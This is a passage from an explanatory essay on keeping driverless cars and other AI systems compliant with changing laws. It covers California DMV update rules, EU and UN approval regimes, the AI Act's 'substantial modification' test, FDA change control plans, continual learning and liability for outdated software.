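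California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) drops an annual alternative from the manufacturer's certification about updates. Manufacturers previously certified that they would, when necessary, make updates available "at least annually or" by the effective date, which a company could have read as a choice between the two.

When somebody other than the manufacturer owns or leases the car, the manufacturer must also tell that person about each update and how to get it, and must not let the car drive itself on public roads until the update is installed. But this rule covers only updates that the manufacturer has "fully validated and released". If the manufacturer breaks its promise by missing the deadline, there is no released update to install, so the rule does not stop the customer's car from driving itself according to the old law.

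The 2025 proposal would have applied the same ban to every car, including the manufacturer's own fleet. That could have discouraged staged releases like the one Waymo used for its school-bus correction, because an update available to the first cars might have grounded all the others.

The deadline also works better for statutes than for court rulings, which leave the text of the Vehicle Code unchanged. The general promise to comply presumably covers the Code as courts interpret it, but the regulation sets no deadline for cars to follow a new interpretation.

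### When the notice is shorter than the work

Most new California statutes take effect on 1 January, roughly three months after the governor signs the last of the year's bills. City ordinances generally take effect after 30 days, and urgent ones immediately. If a developer needs 60 days to release an update, as in the earlier retraining example, and starts work on the day a rule is adopted, the update will be ready in time for a statute that takes effect on 1 January. It will be 30 days late for an ordinary ordinance and 60 days late for an urgent one.

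The certification makes no allowance for short notice, but the California DMV gave companies with testing permits 120 days to establish the processes needed for new reports on matters such as mileage and hard braking.

A manufacturer that cannot finish an update in time can still obey the law by keeping its cars away from places where the new rule applies, though it loses business. If a city sets a larger passing distance for cyclists, the company can route its cars around streets that are too narrow, or withdraw them from the city until the update is ready. If the city has only changed a speed limit, a new map entry may be enough, and the regulations separately require manufacturers to have a process for continually updating their maps.

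The state does not have to approve each update first. A separate section, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also contains, lists seven changes that need prior approval:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles an hour above the approved one
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a condition that restricted the car's operation
- a new make or model of vehicle
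- different days or hours of operation.

Following an amended traffic rule is not on the list. This matters because an application for approval costs $3,275 and needs an updated safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe. For most cars, the application also needs at least 25,000 miles of test driving. The department then has 30 business days just to tell the manufacturer whether the application is complete.

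Nearly all of the listed changes allow a car to do more. A manufacturer can therefore follow a stricter law without approval, but may have to wait before using a more lenient one. If the legislature raised the limit on a road from 45 to 65 miles an hour, a car approved for a top speed of 45 could not use the new limit until the department approved an application. This arrangement is sensible because a car that follows an old, stricter rule seldom breaks the new one.

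### How the regulator finds out

If a manufacturer breaks the regulations, the department can reduce the company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a test driver in the car. It can also suspend or revoke the permit, normally after 30 days' written notice but immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. The department can take these steps only after it learns that the cars are breaking a rule.

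Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 statute, AB 1777, has let police officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The notice records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the number plate, and that the car was driving itself. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it urgent.

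Under a 2024 draft of the bill, published by LegiScan, a manufacturer would have been cited for its cars' minor offences, as a human driver would be. The enacted version, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, provides for notices instead of traffic tickets. A notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it.

The notices could still be good evidence that software is out of date. After an incident, the department can ask for the version number of the software in the car. Suppose a new rule starts on 1 January and the police issue forty notices for breaches of it in the first month. If all forty cars were running December's software, the cause is probably a missing update. If half of them had the update, the update probably doesn't work.

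This depends on what an officer can see from the roadside. An officer would easily notice a car driving past a stopped school bus, but few officers could tell whether a car left a cyclist 1.3 metres of space or 1.5.

### Approval under UN and EU rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system (a set of company procedures for keeping the car safe from design to retirement). It must also show by simulation, track tests and real-world trials that the car complies with traffic rules, and monitor and report on the car's performance after release.

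According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these procedures than on fixed tests with a pass mark. That should suit changing law, because an authority that has audited how a company handles changes has less need to examine each one. But much then depends on how strictly the authorities audit, and they do not yet have agreed guidance on this. In March 2027, the forum may adopt a document on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to ask for (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

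In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires an authority to approve a type of driverless vehicle before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer must document how it checked that the vehicle respects traffic rules. But the regulation leaves member states free to regulate how such vehicles operate in traffic. A national parliament can therefore change a rule that an approved car has learned while the approval stays the same.

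The regulation also provides for an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. Under the EU's general law on vehicle approval, a manufacturer must report changes to the details on which the approval is based, and the authority decides whether to amend the approval or require a new one. A change to one number in an explicit rule would be easy to assess. Retraining is harder to assess because it may also alter how the car merges or brakes, and the manufacturer has to test for this before it can report what has changed.

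### Changes approved in advance

The EU's AI Act has a general rule about changes to approved systems. The Act largely leaves driverless cars to vehicle law. Its strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, including some that help judges research the law or help officials decide who is entitled to benefits. These requirements were originally due to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the court and benefits uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

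Under the Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must assess whether the system meets the requirements before release, and again after any "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial only if the supplier did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the supplier determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

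Suppose a benefits office uses a trained system to assess claims, and the legislature raises the income limit. If the supplier's original documents explained how the system would be retrained for a new limit and which tests it would then have to pass, the update would probably not be a substantial modification. If the legislature instead made entitlement depend on the claimant's medical history, the system would need new inputs and new training data, and the supplier could hardly argue that it had planned for this. It is unclear how general a plan can be and still cover changes that fall between these two cases. A supplier can foresee that income limits will change, but not what every amendment will contain.

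A second assessment need not take long. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the supplier does the assessment itself, without an outside body, and much of the work is testing it should do anyway. Leaving the system unchanged may also breach the Act, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. A system that applies last year's income limit is arguably no longer accurate.

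American law has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Since the end of 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit such a plan to the Food and Drug Administration with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

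A plan of this kind could work for traffic law. A car manufacturer might get advance approval for any minimum passing distance between one and two metres, along with a set of simulated roads on which each new version must drive safely. If the legislature then chose a metre and a half, the company would run the agreed tests and release the update. Like the switches in Alcaraz's simulated taxi, the plan would work only for changes the developer had prepared for. This limitation is greater for law than for medicine, because medical device manufacturers choose their own changes, whereas driverless cars must follow changes chosen by a legislature.

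### Systems that keep changing after approval

A plan can at least describe updates that a developer makes one at a time. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers what would happen if models learned permanently from everyday use. Some products already change very often. Wilf-Townsend notes that the company Cursor updates one of its coding models several times a day, but the company makes those updates itself. When he wrote, no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that kept learning from its users as a person does.

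If one did, he argues, rules that treat a model as a finished product would work badly. An audit before release would describe the model only as it was at the time. Some laws, including the AI Act and California's SB 53, select models for regulation partly by the computing power used to train them, but that measure would become a poorer guide to what a model can do. If every user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users.

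Copies of one legal assistant could therefore fall out of date differently. A copy in a busy tenancy practice might learn the new rule on emailed objections within weeks, while a copy that mostly reads a client's old correspondence might keep the old rule or even relearn it after an update. A regulator that tested the developer's original version would find neither problem.

Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, or for limits on how developers let their models change. He points out that monitoring each user's copy could raise serious privacy concerns. These would be acute for a law firm's assistant, because much of the material its copy learned from would be confidential. A less intrusive method would be to give every copy the same invented legal questions each night and suspend any that failed. Nobody would have to read users' documents, but the test would catch only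 errors that the questions covered.

Military lawyers face a similar problem. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, it is no longer the same system the lawyers reviewed. States could stop the learning before the review and allow more only between reviews, or they could repeat the review whenever the weapon's behaviour changes, as US policy on autonomous weapons does for testing. Either way, the weapon adapts only as fast as people can check it, and someone must decide how large a change makes it a new weapon.

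### Fast correction or checked correction

Checking an update keeps the old rule in use for longer, but an unchecked update could put a new fault into every copy at once. Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses after a routine software update that the company had tested.

A rough calculation shows when a check is worth the wait. Suppose a fraction p of updates contain a serious fault, each such fault costs F dollars, and the check catches a fraction q of them. The check then saves qpF dollars on average. If the stale rule costs c dollars a day in the meantime, the longest delay that pays for itself is

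qpF/c days.

The table uses invented figures to show how the answer depends on what can go wrong. It assumes the $1,000 a day from the earlier example, that one update in twenty has a serious fault, and that the check finds half of the faulty updates.

| Cost of a serious fault | Average saving from the check | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2,500 | 2.5 days |
| $1 million | $25,000 | 25 days |
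| $10 million | $250,000 | 250 days |

A single approval period for every update would therefore be too long for some and too short for others. An assistant that drafts letters for a lawyer to read belongs near the top of the table, and a car near the bottom. The kind of update matters as much as the kind of system. If a developer changes one figure in an explicit rule, a serious fault might occur once in 200 updates instead of once in 20, and each worthwhile delay falls to a tenth of its length. This favours keeping figures and dates outside the trained part of a system, since a regulator can then safely approve most amendments with little delay.

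The calculation assumes that the system keeps operating under the old rule while the check runs, but often it doesn't have to. The car can avoid the affected streets, and the assistant can refer questions about the amended provision to a person. Each day of checking then means lost business instead of broken law, so a thorough check is easier to justify. California's rules encourage this approach. They set a strict deadline but don't require approval for the update itself, so a company that isn't ready can only withdraw its cars or break its promise.

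Legislatures could also reduce the conflict. They already choose the commencement date, and they could set it a fixed period after the final details are published for rules that machines have to follow. A transport department could publish test scenarios with a new traffic rule, so that every manufacturer checked its update against the same ones. Manufacturers would then need less time to interpret the rule, and the regulator could compare their results.

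### Who pays during the lag

Suppose a new minimum passing distance takes effect in California, and three weeks later a driverless car still using the old one injures a cyclist as it passes. The manufacturer is the obvious defendant. It promised to update the car by the date the new distance took effect, and it must have insurance, a bond or its own funds to cover judgments for injuries its cars cause.

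The company is still not automatically liable. California law presumes that a person who breaks a safety rule and injures someone the rule protects was negligent, but the person can rebut this by showing that they acted as a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have. A manufacturer might argue that 30 days' notice was too short for a 60-day update. The cyclist's lawyer would answer that the company could have kept the car off that road. It is unsettled how courts will apply a presumption written for people to a company whose software was driving.

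The EU's new Product Liability Directive is clearer about missing updates. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if a defect arose only after the sale, but not if the defect arose because of a missing safety update that was within its control. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. An injured cyclist could rely on it, but a tenant who lost her flat because of outdated advice would need a claim in contract or negligence.

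Owners can also bear part of the loss. In Britain, an insurer can limit what it pays to an owner who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. In California, the manufacturer must stop the car from driving itself until the owner installs the update.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies have shaped a system. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company that retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually makes the model discriminate anyway. The agent caused the change but may have had no way to notice it. Several companies can likewise contribute to a legal assistant being out of date. The developer of the underlying model may never have promised current law, the company that built the assistant may have relied on the model's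 knowledge, and the law firm may have switched off the search tool because it was slow.

A person who receives wrong advice usually has a claim against whoever gave it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misstated the airline's refund rules, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A lawyer who passes on a superseded rule is answerable to the client, even if the rule came from software. Whether the lawyer can recover the money from the software company depends mostly on their contract, which often excludes liability for errors in the output.
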